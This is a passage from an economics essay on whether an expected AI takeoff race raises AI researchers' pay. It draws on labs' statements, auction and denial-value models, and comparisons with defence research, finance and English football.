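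The near tie in November is therefore good evidence that leads fade at today's pace of progress, but poor evidence about what would happen in a takeoff. It may also strengthen the case for a premium. If the top labs are level, nobody knows which would enter a takeoff first, and an extra month changes the odds of winning most when the race is that close.

### What the labs expect

Dario Amodei's remark about turning a temporary lead into a durable advantage shows that at least one chief executive takes the possibility seriously. His company later told investors that its models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research", in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the October prospectus for its stock market listing, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Mowshowitz, a commentator who reviewed the filing at length,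 concludes that Anthropic's core business plan is recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves AI, and that the company claims it will otherwise lose to its rivals.

This is Mowshowitz's summary, not Anthropic's wording. Even if it is accurate, Anthropic could think it must automate its research without thinking that a small lead is decisive. If a rival automated and made three years of ordinary progress in one year, a lab that kept its ordinary pace would end up two years of progress behind. With a κ of only 0.075, that lab would have about a 14% chance of winning, but at the same κ, a one-month lead in an otherwise level race would raise its chance by less than two percentage points.

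Anthropic was more specific about timing a week later, in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). *Anthropic Flags RSI Threshold Nearing in S-1A* (Hunt, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned it might imminently meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (凤凰网, 2026), which translates parts of the amendment into Chinese, adds that the warning is based on internal measurements and expectations for the next models. Anthropic hasn't judged any current model to be over the threshold, but it admits that it has been slow to notice large accelerations in its research in the past.

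In May, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). An executive who believes this has an obvious reason to care which company is ahead in 2027.

It's hard to know how much weight to put on such statements. 凤凰网 notes that sceptics may see the warning as publicity, since a prospectus also has to sell shares. Companies also have a legal incentive to list every risk they can think of, so warning that something may happen soon doesn't mean they think it probably will. In *No need to panic about Anthropic's new blog*, Marcus argues that results Anthropic published earlier in the year show AI becoming a useful coding tool, and he thinks AI able to do anything a human can will require new ideas. If he is right, Anthropic may be mistaking faster programming for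 the start of a takeoff.

A company's actions are harder to fake than its written statements, but also harder to interpret. Fortune (2026) reported that in June Anthropic favoured a pause in AI development only if several well-resourced labs in several countries stopped too. A company would take this position if it thought leads were decisive, but also if it feared losing customers or thought its rivals were less careful. In its prospectus, Anthropic also commits to weighing shareholders' money against "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI", so its executives may want to be ahead for reasons other than the financial reward.

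We can't infer much about Meta, Google or OpenAI from any of this. Anthropic's executives seem to expect AI to speed up research soon and to believe that falling behind would be very damaging. It is less clear whether they also think a lead of a few weeks would be decisive.

### Automation that hasn't happened yet

A race premium can arise before AI has automated any research. In the takeoff scenario, a small lead is valuable now because AI will do the research later. A lab that stopped expecting this would lose its main reason to pay a fortune for a lead of a few hours, although it might still pay something extra to win customers before its rivals did.

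Labs in 2026 have some automation and expect much more. PitchBook reports that Anthropic merges more than 80% of its production code through Claude, and that its engineers ship eight times as much code a day as in 2021 to 2024. Code isn't research progress, but part of a researcher's current pay may well reflect tools that already make the work more productive. The rest could include a premium for a takeoff that may not happen.

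The value of a lead today depends on when the lab expects takeoff to start, because leads shrink over time. Suppose a researcher gains a lab one day of lead today, and leads have a half-life of twelve months, the longer of PitchBook's estimates. If takeoff starts in two years, a quarter of that day will be left by then. If it starts in ten years, less than a thousandth will be left, and the lab has almost no reason to pay extra today for a good starting position. As the expected date approached, the premium would double every year, even if research productivity stayed the same.

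The same expectation shortens the time in which human researchers are worth paying for. Take a researcher who is worth $2 million a year to a lab without a race and $5 million with one, as in the first section's example. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that the $5 million stays constant until AI takes over the work, after which the researcher is worth nothing to the lab:

| What the lab expects | Most it will pay for the first year | Most it will pay for four years |
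|---|---|---|
| No race and no automation | $2 million | $8 million |
| A race, with automation after four years | $5 million | $20 million |
| A race, with automation after two years | $5 million | $10 million |
| A race, with automation after one year | $5 million | $5 million |

In the last row, yearly pay is two and a half times as high as it would be without a race, but the four-year contract is worth less. The contract is worth the same with or without a race when the lab expects automation after about 19 months. Yearly pay could therefore rise steeply while the total value of long contracts falls.

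A lab that expects to need people only briefly would prefer to sign them for a year, while researchers with the same expectation would want four years guaranteed. Paying much of the money early is one compromise. Matt Deitke could reportedly receive up to 40% of his package from Meta in the first year, rather than the 25% he would get from equal payments. That would make sense if Meta thinks the first year matters most, but companies often pay more at the start to persuade someone to join.

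The assumption that researchers become worthless is also questionable. Hunt reports that Anthropic doesn't expect to be able to let Claude design successive models safely without meaningful human supervision, even if this becomes technically possible, and is considering changes to its safety policy to keep people in control. If labs still need people during a takeoff, those people could be worth more than ever. When research runs at three times the ordinary pace, an hour spent waiting for someone's decision loses three hours of ordinary progress. The last two years of a four-year contract might then be the most valuable.

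A lab that can't tell which will happen might pay for the long contract anyway. Suppose it treats Clark's 60% as the chance that researchers stop being useful at the end of 2028, and signs a researcher for four years from January 2027. By the table's figures, the contract is worth $10 million if AI takes over the research after two years and $20 million if it doesn't. The average is $14 million, still well above the $8 million the lab would have paid without a race.

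## When does a more valuable lead raise researchers' pay?

A more valuable lead raises researchers' pay only if labs have to offer more to hire or keep them. In the first section's example, a race raised the most a lab would pay a researcher from $2 million to $5 million a year. But if nobody else offers more than $2 million, the lab can hire that researcher for slightly more than $2 million. How much the researcher gets depends on whether a second lab wants them just as badly, how easily the labs could find someone else, and how much harm the researcher could do by working for a rival.

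### A second bidder

In an auction, the price stops rising when the second-keenest bidder gives up. Much the same happens when labs compete for one researcher. The winner has to beat the runner-up's best offer, but has no reason to go much higher. With the first section's figures, three labs might bid like this:

| Who expects a decisive race | Lab A would pay | Lab B would pay | Lab C would pay | The researcher gets about |
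|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $2 million | $2 million | $2 million | $2 million |
| Only Lab A | $5 million | $2 million | $2 million | $2 million |
| Labs A and B | $5 million | $5 million | $2 million | $5 million |
| All three | $5 million | $5 million | $5 million | $5 million |

The whole premium appears when Lab B also comes to expect a takeoff, even if the researcher works for Lab A throughout. A lab that is alone in expecting a takeoff, or whose rivals have all given up, pays almost no premium, however much it values its lead. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, argue that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, where one firm can serve everyone more cheaply than several. If they are right, researchers can earn a race premium only while at least two labs think they can win.

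In the two-lab model from earlier, the leader and the follower value an extra month equally if they agree about the prize and κ. The losing bidder then offers as much as the winner is willing to pay, so the researcher gets the entire premium. A lab keeps some of it only if its rival is less convinced of the lead's value or can't afford to bid.

China may have seen something like the case in the table's third row. According to 华尔街见闻, ByteDance used to pay the most for AI talent there, but in the past year Tencent has also begun hiring aggressively. The pay an ordinary researcher would accept doubled in that year. Over about the same period, nearly 70 specialists left ByteDance's main model unit, and roughly 30 of them went to Tencent, according to ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026). But Tencent wasn't the only new source of money,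 because several Chinese startups also raised large sums or went public.

The second bidder is often the researcher's current employer. In June 2025, Meta reportedly hired eight OpenAI researchers in about a week. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, then promised staff that the company would fight to keep its talent, within reason, according to Axios (2025). *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* reports that he also said executives were "recalibrating" pay. Meta's offers could therefore have raised the pay of people who never considered leaving.

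### Why the runner-up might not bid

Fortune (2025) reported in August that the chief executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and the chip company AMD all said they wouldn't match poaching offers, and that some said they hadn't needed to. Several researchers had also turned down enormous packages. Mission and loyalty mostly change the level of pay, not how much a race adds to it, so these refusals are weak evidence that they can cancel a race premium.

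Suppose a researcher would accept $1 million a year less to stay where they are. If rivals offer $2 million, the researcher's employer can keep them for $1 million. If a race pushes the rivals' offer up to $5 million, the employer has to pay $4 million. Loyalty saves the employer $1 million in both cases, but the race still adds $3 million to the researcher's pay. Only someone who wouldn't leave at any price gets no premium, because their employer can ignore other labs' offers.

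Anthropic tries to find people who care about more than money. *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) reports that the company asks candidates what they would do if its stock fell to zero. *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei was worried about employees joining for the wrong reasons. Amodei also asks new hires to tell the companies they rejected why they turned them down. "After that's happened five times, the other company gets ..." he said (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why they turned*). A rival that is sick of losing might stop bidding for people who prefer Anthropic, which would let Anthropic pay them less, or it might bid more.

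Retention figures fit the idea that some labs inspire more loyalty than others. In spring 2025, the venture capital firm SignalFire put retention at about 80% for Anthropic, 78% for DeepMind, 67% for OpenAI and 64% for Meta, according to Invezz's *Why is tech at war over AI talent?* (2025). But people also stay because they expect their shares to rise, and Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) describes how top researchers continue to move between labs despite enormous pay. A lab that researchers like less has to pay more to attract them, so part of Meta's high offers may compensate for working at Meta, regardless of the race.

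Non-compete terms, which stop someone from joining a rival for a time after they leave, can also remove the second bidder. California, where most of the leading American labs are based, generally doesn't enforce them. Elsewhere, a lab may be able to keep a researcher from joining a rival for some months without outbidding anyone, though it might have to pay the researcher during that time.

A runner-up's bid is also limited by how much money it can raise. If a startup values a researcher at $375 million but can raise only $50 million, a richer lab can hire the researcher for slightly more than $50 million. Newer labs face this constraint. Invezz's *Inside the great AI talent war draining startups, powering Big Tech's ambitions* (2026) reports that by April 2026, Meta had hired a fifth founding member of Thinking Machines Lab, the startup of OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati. Such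 startups have raised billions of dollars and still struggle to keep their researchers.

Cash is less of a limit for the largest companies. The four biggest cloud companies planned to spend more than $700 billion on data centres and AI chips in 2026, and even very high salaries are small by comparison. But salaries and chips compete for the same cash, and Amazon's capital spending was about to exceed the cash its business generates in a year. If lenders became more cautious, pay could fall even if companies valued a lead as much as before.

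Labs can get around a shortage of cash by paying in shares. OpenAI's stock compensation grew more than fivefold in a year to $4.4 billion, well above its revenue, according to a report by The Information that *Meta Lures Talent* cites. Shares make pay harder to interpret in several ways:

- If investors become more optimistic about a lab, its researchers get richer without a new offer from anyone.
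- A researcher who leaves early forfeits shares that they haven't yet earned, so a rival has to replace them. Meta's 2025 offers included compensation for this, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*. If someone would lose $20 million by leaving, a $30 million offer is a raise of only $10 million.
- Shares in a lab are partly a bet on the same race. A researcher who doubts that the lab will win should want more of them, or ask for cash.

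### Too few people

Even with two determined bidders, pay won't rise much if higher pay quickly brings in more researchers. The supply elasticity measures this response. At an elasticity of 0.2, a 1% rise in pay attracts 0.2% more researchers, and at an elasticity of 3 it attracts 3% more.

As an illustration, suppose that labs' compute is fixed and that a researcher's marginal product falls with the square root of headcount, so that quadrupling the number of researchers halves what one more adds. A race then makes each day of progress worth four times as much. Labs hire until pay equals the value of what the marginal researcher adds, which means that pay rises by a factor of

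*4^(1 / (1 + ε/2))*

where ε is the supply elasticity. The table shows what happens to pay and to everything else:

| Supply elasticity | Pay per researcher | Number of researchers | Research progress | Total spending on pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 times | unchanged | unchanged | 4 times |
| 0.2 | 3.5 times | 1.3 times | 1.1 times | 4.5 times |
| 1 | 2.5 times | 2.5 times | 1.6 times | 6.3 times |
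| 3 | 1.7 times | 5.3 times | 2.3 times | 9.2 times |

When the supply of researchers is inelastic, labs pay 3.5 times as much per person and get only about 13% more progress. When it is elastic, pay rises much less, but labs spend twice as much in total because they hire many more people. The race can therefore be intense even if individual pay rises only modestly. If labs also bought more compute, each new researcher would have more to work with, so pay would rise further than in the table.

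Nobody seems to have measured the elasticity of supply for frontier researchers, but it is probably low for the most experienced ones. A headhunter told 华尔街见闻 that about 200 people in all of China could lead a large pre-training run, the initial and most expensive stage of training a model. ByteDance's list of core researchers to pursue in 2024 had a few hundred names. Higher pay can't quickly produce more people with this experience, because they learned their skills on clusters of ten thousand or more chips, which very few companies own, and only a handful of people at each company get to direct a run.

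Higher pay can attract beginners faster than it can produce experienced researchers. Top Chinese companies now pay doctoral interns in core areas 5,000 to 6,000 yuan a day, up from an average of about 10,000 yuan a month two years earlier. One student was earning 5,000 yuan a day, and his manager had told him he could earn 3 million yuan a year after graduating. He wanted to graduate immediately, but he would need several more years to become an experienced leader of training runs. If labs expect a takeoff in two or three years, people who start a doctorate now will mostly arrive too late to hold pay down.

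A single lab faces a more elastic supply of researchers than the industry does, because it can hire from its rivals. So one lab that comes to value progress more can raise pay by more than the first table suggests. Suppose two labs share a fixed number of equally good researchers, and only one of them comes to value progress four times as much. With the same square-root rule, that lab would hire until it had 16 of every 17 researchers. Pay would then be 2.9 times as high, because the other lab would be so short of researchers that it would offer that much for one more. A real lab would stop earlier, because each extra hire would also raise the pay of its existing staff.

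### Keeping a researcher from a rival

In the earlier example of a level two-lab race, a researcher who saves seven hours was worth $187.5 million, assuming the rival's speed stayed the same whether or not the lab hired them. If the researcher would otherwise join the rival, the lab will be seven hours ahead if it hires them and seven hours behind if it doesn't. Hiring them therefore shifts the lead by 14 hours and is worth twice as much, $375 million. Half of this is denial value, which comes from keeping the researcher away from the rival. The rival makes the same calculation, so the researcher can get close to the full $375 million.

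When a lab hires a researcher from a rival, it gains that person's work and the rival loses it. Fortune (2025) reported in December that Mark Chen said Meta had $10 billion to spend on talent and had pursued half of his direct reports. Rob Seamans, an economist at New York University, sees Meta's hiring spree as a defensive move to keep scarce talent from competitors, according to BambooHR's *What Meta's free-agency frenzy means for the future of AI talent*. But Meta also needed people for a new research group it was building, so we can't tell how much it paid to keep them from rivals.

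The idea is older than AI. *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons* (Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti, 1996) begins with Ukraine, which inherited 176 intercontinental missiles from the Soviet Union. The United States and Russia had no use for the missiles but badly wanted to keep them from anyone else. Ukraine agreed to give them up, and received hundreds of millions of dollars in American aid and the cancellation of perhaps $900 million in debts to Russia.

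In their model, one seller has a single object that can't be divided, and a buyer suffers a loss if somebody else gets it. The loss can depend on who that is. The most the seller can get from a buyer is

*price = what the object is worth to the buyer + the loss the buyer fears most if a rival gets it*

Jehiel and colleagues apply this to superstars, whose price also reflects the profits an employer would lose if a competitor hired them.

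A researcher could even earn as much by joining no lab as by joining one. In a level race between three labs with the same prize and κ, a researcher who saves seven hours is worth $167 million to the lab that hires them and costs each of the other two $83 million. A lab would therefore pay up to $250 million to hire the researcher rather than lose them to a rival. The researcher could earn the same $250 million by charging all three labs $83 million each to join none of them. The totals match because the race only redistributes the prize, so the hiring lab gains exactly what the other two lose together.

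To do this, the researcher would have to convince each lab that they would join a rival if it refused to pay, and all three that they would join none of the labs once paid. Jehiel and colleagues assume that a seller can make such commitments. A researcher who wants to keep doing research usually can't make them, so ordinary bidding is a better guide to pay.

With three or more labs, the denial value also depends on which rival would get the researcher. Jehiel and Moldovanu (2005), in *Allocative and Informational Externalities in Auctions and Related Mechanisms*, stress that what bidders will pay in such auctions depends on how the auction is likely to turn out. Suppose two labs each have a 45% chance of winning and a third has 10%. Under the three-way version of the logistic curve, either of the stronger labs would pay up to $338 million to keep the researcher from the other, but only $219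 million to keep them from the third. Jehiel and Moldovanu (1996), in *Strategic nonparticipation*, found that in some markets a buyer does best by not bidding at all, even though staying out doesn't protect it from the harm of another buyer's winning. A lab might therefore let another lab outbid the rival it fears most.

Keeping an employee away from rivals matters most when the employee knows secrets. Researchers call the choices behind a model its recipe, including its size, its mix of data and the tricks that made training work. A lab already knows its own recipe, so it learns nothing more by keeping an employee who knows it, but losing them may give the recipe to a rival. In 2024 ByteDance hired Zhou Chang, who had been responsible for multimodal pre-training at Alibaba, for a salary in the tens of millions of yuan. 华尔街见闻 credits him with a rapid breakthrough that became the basis of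 ByteDance's successful video model, Seedance. The value of keeping employees from rivals can disappear quickly, because once every serious rival has learned the recipe from even one person, the lab has little reason to pay a premium to everyone else who knows it. Candidates sometimes reveal their team's methods in job interviews.

### Traders and bankers

The closest worked-out theory of denial value comes from finance. In *Compensating Financial Experts*, Glode and Lowery (2016) ask why Wall Street firms pay traders more than the traders earn for them. In their model, several firms compete for a limited number of equally skilled people. Each firm can employ them as bankers, who increase the total profit available by finding profitable investments, or as traders. Traders judge what securities are worth when firms trade with one another, which only helps their employer get a larger share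 of that profit.

If a firm doesn't hire a trader, a competitor will, and the firm may later find that trader on the other side of a deal, so every firm bids defensively. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Glode gives the example of a trader who would gain a firm $5 million, or cost it $5 million if they worked for the other side, so the firm would pay up to $10 million to hire them. Glode and Lowery call the second $5 million a defense premium.

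The 2012 manuscript of the paper works out how this depends on the number of firms, *N*. A firm trades with each of the other *N* − 1 firms equally often, so it meets the trader it failed to hire with a probability of 1/(*N* − 1). In equilibrium, a trader's pay is

*pay = what the trader earns for the firm × N / (N − 1)*

The trader's pay is double their own product with two firms, one and a half times with three, and almost equal to it with many. At this pay, a firm does no better by hiring a trader than by letting a competitor hire them. It would be better off if nobody hired them.

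The logistic race gives exactly the same ratio when the labs are level. For the researcher who saves seven hours, with the same prize and κ as before, the figures are:

| Number of level labs | Value to the lab that hires the researcher | Denial value | Most a lab will pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $187.5 million | $187.5 million | $375 million |
| 3 | $167 million | $83 million | $250 million |
| 6 | $104 million | $21 million | $125 million |

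In a race between labs, adding employers first raises pay, because researchers become scarce enough to fight over, and then lowers it, because losing someone to one of many rivals does less damage. Economists usually expect more employers to mean higher pay. A recruiter quoted by ChinaTechNews says about a dozen Chinese companies can still afford heavy pre-training, and that their number is falling. Pay for the best specialists has nevertheless reached 20 million yuan a year. A growing defense premium could be part of the reason, but so could demand from companies that build AI applications.

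The premium also exists only if competitors can use the people a firm turns away. In Glode and Lowery's model, a firm can have too many traders, because other firms become unwilling to deal with a firm that knows much more than they do. If there are enough traders for every firm to reach that limit, their pay falls to what they could earn outside finance. Compute might impose a similar limit on AI labs. If a rival already has more researchers than its chips can support, hiring another does little harm to other labs.

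Bankers earn less than traders, even though both add the same value to their employer at the margin. Firms sometimes have to sell the investments their bankers found, often at a discount, and the firms that buy them share in the gain. As Glode and Lowery put it, hiring a banker is similar to providing a public good. A firm benefits a little from bankers who work elsewhere, so it has less reason to outbid other firms for them.

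Safety researchers at AI labs might be in a similar position. In Gan's race, a catastrophe at any lab destroys every lab's stake, so a safety researcher who works for a rival still protects everyone. If a safety researcher is worth $5 million to a lab as its own employee and $2 million as a rival's, the lab should bid only the $3 million difference. Researchers who publish their methods would also earn less than those who keep equally good ideas secret.

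That gap disappears if employers can easily move people between jobs. In the 2012 manuscript, a firm that loses a banker replaces them with one of its traders, so poaching its bankers weakens its trading as much as poaching its traders would. Everyone then earns a trader's pay. A safety researcher who could just as well improve a lab's next model should therefore get the full race premium, even if they never do that work.

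The comparison with trading has limits because Glode and Lowery assume that firms know how skilled each person is and that people go to the highest bidder. Their traders also create nothing, whereas almost all AI research produces something useful, so denial doubles only the part of a researcher's value that comes from the race. In the first section's example, the race accounted for $3 million of the $5 million, so in a level two-lab race the denial value raises the ceiling to $8 million, not $10 million.

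### Where the money goes

If every lab bids this way for the same people, the labs as a group may gain nothing. Suppose two labs are level, each employs 100 researchers who each save it seven hours, and nobody else can do the work. At $375 million per researcher, each lab pays $37.5 billion. Both labs are a month faster than they would be without these people, so each still has a 50% chance of winning, the same as if neither had paid a premium. Together they have paid the researchers $75 billion, or 7.5% of the trillion-dollar prize.

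Refusing to pay wouldn't leave a lab much better off. If all 100 of its researchers left for the rival, it would fall two months behind, and its chance of winning would drop to about 46.3%. That would reduce its expected prize by $37.4 billion, almost exactly what it would save on pay.

Glode and Lowery describe high pay in their model as a transfer from a firm's owners to its workers. The transfer itself wastes nothing, but it is wasteful when people choose work that only moves profits between firms over work that creates them. Constant hiring and leaving could also be wasteful. In one year, Meta hired 778 research scientists and lost 785, according to figures from People in AI that 宁 cites. Meta may still have gained if the people who joined were better than those who left.

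The odds stay the same only if the number of researchers is fixed and the labs bid equally. If higher pay brings in people from universities or other industries, every lab gets faster. Each then collects any prize sooner, although in Gan's model they would also have less time for safety work. If only one lab raises its pay, it can gain a real lead until the others respond. Bidding may also move people to labs where they can do better work, such as those with more chips.

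All the labs would be richer if they agreed not to bid, but such agreements are hard to sustain. Jehiel and colleagues show why with an example in which buyers all promise to stay away from a sale. If the others keep the promise, any one buyer can break it and get the object for no more than it is worth to them, without paying extra to keep it from a rival. A lab that knew its rivals weren't bidding would face the same temptation. American competition law also generally forbids employers from agreeing not to hire one another's staff, so the labs couldn't enforce the promise by contract.

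## Have larger prizes raised pay elsewhere without making workers more productive?

Pay in other fields has risen sharply when employers had more money to spend on the same workers, although it is hard to prove that those workers weren't also getting more done. American defence research, finance and English football are useful comparisons with AI because the increase in money was much clearer than any change in the workers. Only football has an explicit prize for beating rivals. Defence research and finance show how pay can rise faster than skill, which isn't quite a race premium.

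### Defence research

A larger research budget can buy more research, or it can raise the pay of the people who already do it. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, compared federal research spending with scientists' and engineers' earnings in the Current Population Survey, a regular US government survey of households. *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists* (Romer, 2001) reports that federal research spending grew by 11% relative to the economy during the defence build-up of 1980 to 1984. By Goolsbee's estimates, this raised physicists' wages by 6.2% and aeronautical engineers' by 5%.

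Differences between occupations make this more convincing. *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (Forbes ASAP, 1999) reports that federal spending had a major effect on the pay of aeronautical, mechanical, metallurgical and electrical engineers from 1968 to 1994. Mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who did little defence work, saw no such gain. If engineers in general had become better at their jobs, the pay of both groups should have risen.

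Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of what research policy achieves may be 30 to 50% too high because they are based on the money spent. On those figures, a programme that seemed to buy $100 million of extra research bought about $67 million to $77 million, and the rest went into higher wages. Private firms without federal money also had to pay their engineers more, so they could afford less research.

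Romer blames the inelastic supply of scientists, since extra money goes entirely into wages if their number can't grow. For example, if spending on physicists' pay rose by 11% and their wages by 6.2%, the money would pay for only about 4.5% more physicists.

Romer had reasons to think the number of American scientists would grow slowly. A research assistant asked 60 leading graduate departments in science and engineering for application material, and none supplied figures on what their graduates earned, even after a second request, while seven of ten business schools included such figures in their first reply. Students who don't know what scientists earn are unlikely to respond when pay rises. Universities also had little reason to move teaching posts from the humanities to engineering. In 1995 they awarded about as many undergraduate engineering degrees as in 1981.

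The number of doctorates awarded in science and engineering rose from about 12,500 a year in the mid-1980s to 19,000 in 1995, but foreign students accounted for more than two-thirds of the growth. High pay doesn't fully explain the increase, since job prospects for new PhDs were generally getting worse. So the supply of researchers could grow, but it took most of a decade and depended heavily on immigration.

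The main weakness of this case is that it doesn't measure what the physicists and engineers produced. A defence build-up pays for aircraft and missiles as well as research, and some of the new projects may have made engineers' work more valuable. Romer also calls the data "crude" and was surprised that they showed such a strong effect. Still, it would be quite a coincidence if engineers had become more productive mainly in the fields where the Pentagon was spending.

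### Finance

In the early 1980s, finance workers earned 5 to 10% more than other private-sector workers. By 2014 they earned about 70% more. The rise was almost the same in Sweden and the United States. The US figures extend a long series by the economists Thomas Philippon and Ariell Reshef, who argued in 2012 that deregulation in the 1980s made finance jobs more complex and increased the demand for skilled people. Consistent with this explanation, education levels and job complexity rose along with pay.

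Böhm, Metzger and Strömberg (2022), in *Since You're So Rich, You Must Be Really Smart*, tested whether finance workers had become more talented. They combined earnings data for the entire Swedish workforce from 1990 to 2017 with scores from the tests that nearly all Swedish men used to take at 18 or 19 for military service. One test resembled an IQ test. In another, a psychologist interviewed each man for 25 minutes and scored traits such as persistence and emotional stability. For women, Böhm and colleagues estimated ability from school grades. The scores predate anyone's career in finance, so working at a bank can't have improved them.

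Finance's average level of talent did not rise along with its relative pay. Finance workers scored above average throughout, but their advantage stayed flat or shrank. In 1990, men with the top interview score were 2.5 times as common in finance as elsewhere, and by 2017 they were only slightly more than twice as common. If talented people had become especially valuable to finance, banks should have outbid other employers for them, and average talent should have risen because finance's share of all jobs barely changed. Finance workers did become more educated relative to others, but changes in ability and education together explain less than 20% of the rise in their relative pay.

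The rise also reached jobs in which exceptional talent hardly matters. The table compares pay in Swedish finance with pay for the same job in other industries, using figures from Böhm and colleagues:

| Job | Difference in 1990 | Difference in 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Office secretaries | 17% more in finance | 57% more |
| Doorkeepers | 7% more | 43% more |
| Corporate lawyers | 11% less | 29% more |
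| Accountants | 7% more | 28% more |
| Programmers and systems designers | 8% more | 13% more |
| Cleaners and helpers | 13% less | 13% less |

A doorkeeper at a bank probably hasn't become so much more productive than a doorkeeper at a factory. The same premium also grew in the United States, from 12% to 33%, so Swedish unions probably aren't the explanation.

Böhm and colleagues think finance firms shared their growing profits with their staff. They matched workers to their employers' accounts and looked at value added per worker, which is roughly the income a firm has left to divide between its staff and its owners. When this rose by 10% at a financial firm, pay there rose by about 1%. Value added per worker in finance went from about twice the level in other industries in 1991 to more than seven times in 2006, so on these estimates profit-sharing accounts for between a third and a half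 of the rise in men's relative pay in finance up to the financial crisis.

Those profits should have attracted enough newcomers to bring pay back down. One reason they didn't may be that people mostly enter finance young, when employers know little about them and connections matter a lot. Among men who had moved to a different county since they were 16, those whose fathers worked in finance were 4.7 percentage points more likely to work in finance at 30 than similar men whose fathers didn't. Böhm and colleagues call this evidence suggestive, since sons may also inherit their fathers' interests.

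The study's weakest point is that it measures profits by value added per worker, which is also a common measure of productivity. If better computers had let the same people manage far more money, the study could have counted the result as profit-sharing. Böhm and colleagues cite evidence that financial services didn't become cheaper to produce, which makes a large productivity gain less likely. The estimate for finance is also imprecise, and ability, education and profits together leave at least a third of the rise unexplained.

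Profit-sharing is different from a race premium. Banks have no reason to bid defensively for doorkeepers, because a doorkeeper who joins a rival doesn't take any trades away from them. Securities dealers and brokers are the best place to look for Glode and Lowery's defense premium. In 1990 they earned about one and a half times as much as the average Swedish worker outside finance, and in 2010 more than four times as much. But there were very few of them in 1990, and their average ability, estimated from school grades, rose from about the 63rd percentile to the 72nd. They also have no counterparts in other industries. Talent is therefore hardest to rule out as an explanation for dealers' and brokers' pay, even though their pay fits a race premium best.

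### English football

Each season, three clubs move up from the Championship, English football's second division, to the Premier League. The Conversation's *How football clubs fail and succeed after reaching England’s Premier League* put the extra income from promotion at £120 million or more in 2017. Promotion to the Championship from the division below was worth about £7 million.

Most of this difference comes from television. In the 2018/19 season, even the lowest-paid Premier League club received £96 million from broadcasting, according to Evans, Walters and Hamil (2021), in *Gambling to achieve success in professional sport*. Only six Championship clubs disclosed more than £10 million from league payments and other media income. The revenue gap kept growing in 2024/25, when Premier League revenue rose 8% to £6.8 billion and Championship revenue fell 2% to £942 million, according to Deloitte's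 *European football revenues surpass €40bn for the first time*. That is about £340 million per Premier League club and £39 million per Championship club.

New broadcasting deals can widen the absolute financial gap between clubs even as the proportional gap narrows. Carreras and Garcia, in *TV Rights, Financial Inequality, and Competitive Balance in European Football*, found this pattern within each of the top English and Spanish leagues. The absolute gap is the one that matters to a club deciding how much to spend on players.

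The best-known figures on footballers' pay are not very informative about the effect of the prize. High Pay Centre (2020) reports that top players' salaries rose by 1,508% between 1992, when the Premier League began, and 2010, while average national wages rose by 186%. Players may not have become much better at football, but far more people were paying to watch them, so each goal was worth more to the club even if it made no difference to the league table.

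Pay in the Championship is harder to explain this way because the clubs' income doesn't cover their costs. In 2021/22 their combined wage bill was 108% of their revenue, the fifth season in a row above 100%, according to The Independent's *Championship clubs’ wage bill exceeds revenue for fifth year running*. It fell to 94% in 2022/23, according to FourFourTwo's *Championship clubs wage review*, and was about 96% in 2024/25. These wage bills include coaches and office staff, but they leave almost nothing for stadiums, travel and everything else. Deloitte's *Championship challenge* (2026) puts the clubs' total losses over 20 seasons at £4.5 billion, although their revenue grew by an average of 6% a year.

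Owners cover much of the shortfall. Twelve Championship clubs received £554 million from their owners in exchange for shares in 2023/24, according to fcbusiness' *EFL Championship clubs financially susceptible*. The owners are paying for something other than the income that players bring in while they play in the Championship.

#### Does overspending win promotion?

Evans and colleagues studied the accounts of 48 clubs from 2004/05 to 2018/19. They left out clubs that had just changed divisions and counted a club as gambling if its wage bill rose by more than both its revenue and its profit did. Clubs gambled in 45% of the 256 club-seasons. They won promotion in 24% of the seasons in which they gambled and in less than 3% of the others.

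If gambling caused the whole difference, it raised a club's chance of promotion by about 21 percentage points. With a prize of £120 million, that would be worth about £25 million, a large sum next to the clubs' average wage bill of about £38 million in 2024/25. But if all 24 clubs gambled, their average chance of promotion would still be one in eight, the same as if none did.

The real effect of gambling is probably smaller. Players often receive a bonus when their club wins promotion, so success can raise the wage bill as well as result from it. UCFB's *The pursuit of happiness* found that wage spending explains just 17% of the points that Championship clubs win.

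Evans and colleagues found no clear sign that clubs gamble more when the prize grows, as they should if the prize drives their spending. The Premier League paid its clubs much more from 2013/14, after a new broadcasting contract, but fewer Championship clubs gambled over the next three seasons. Payments rose again in 2016/17, and the share that gambled was a third that season, two-thirds the next and 40% the one after. The effect of the prize is hard to isolate because new limits on clubs' losses had come into force in 2011/12. The share of clubs that gamble is also a poor measure of pay, because it doesn't show how much they overspend.

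#### A change in the number of winners

Changes in the rules of the Champions League, a lucrative competition for Europe's best clubs, provide a better test. Green, Lozano and Simmons (2015), in *Rank-Order Tournaments, Probability of Winning and Investing in Talent*, used changes over time in the number of places each country gets. That number depends on how the country's clubs performed in European competitions over the previous five years, so no single club can change it much. An extra place makes qualifying more likely, which raises the expected prize without making the players any better.

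Green and colleagues compared clubs in 12 national leagues over four seasons between 2006 and 2014. When a country gained a place in the main group stage, squad market values rose by 19% at clubs that had qualified the year before and by 14% at clubs that had just missed out, though the second estimate is imprecise. An extra place in the playoff round, one step earlier, raised squad values by 20 to 22% at clubs up to six positions short of qualifying. An extra place in the early rounds, where there is little money to win, had no such effect.

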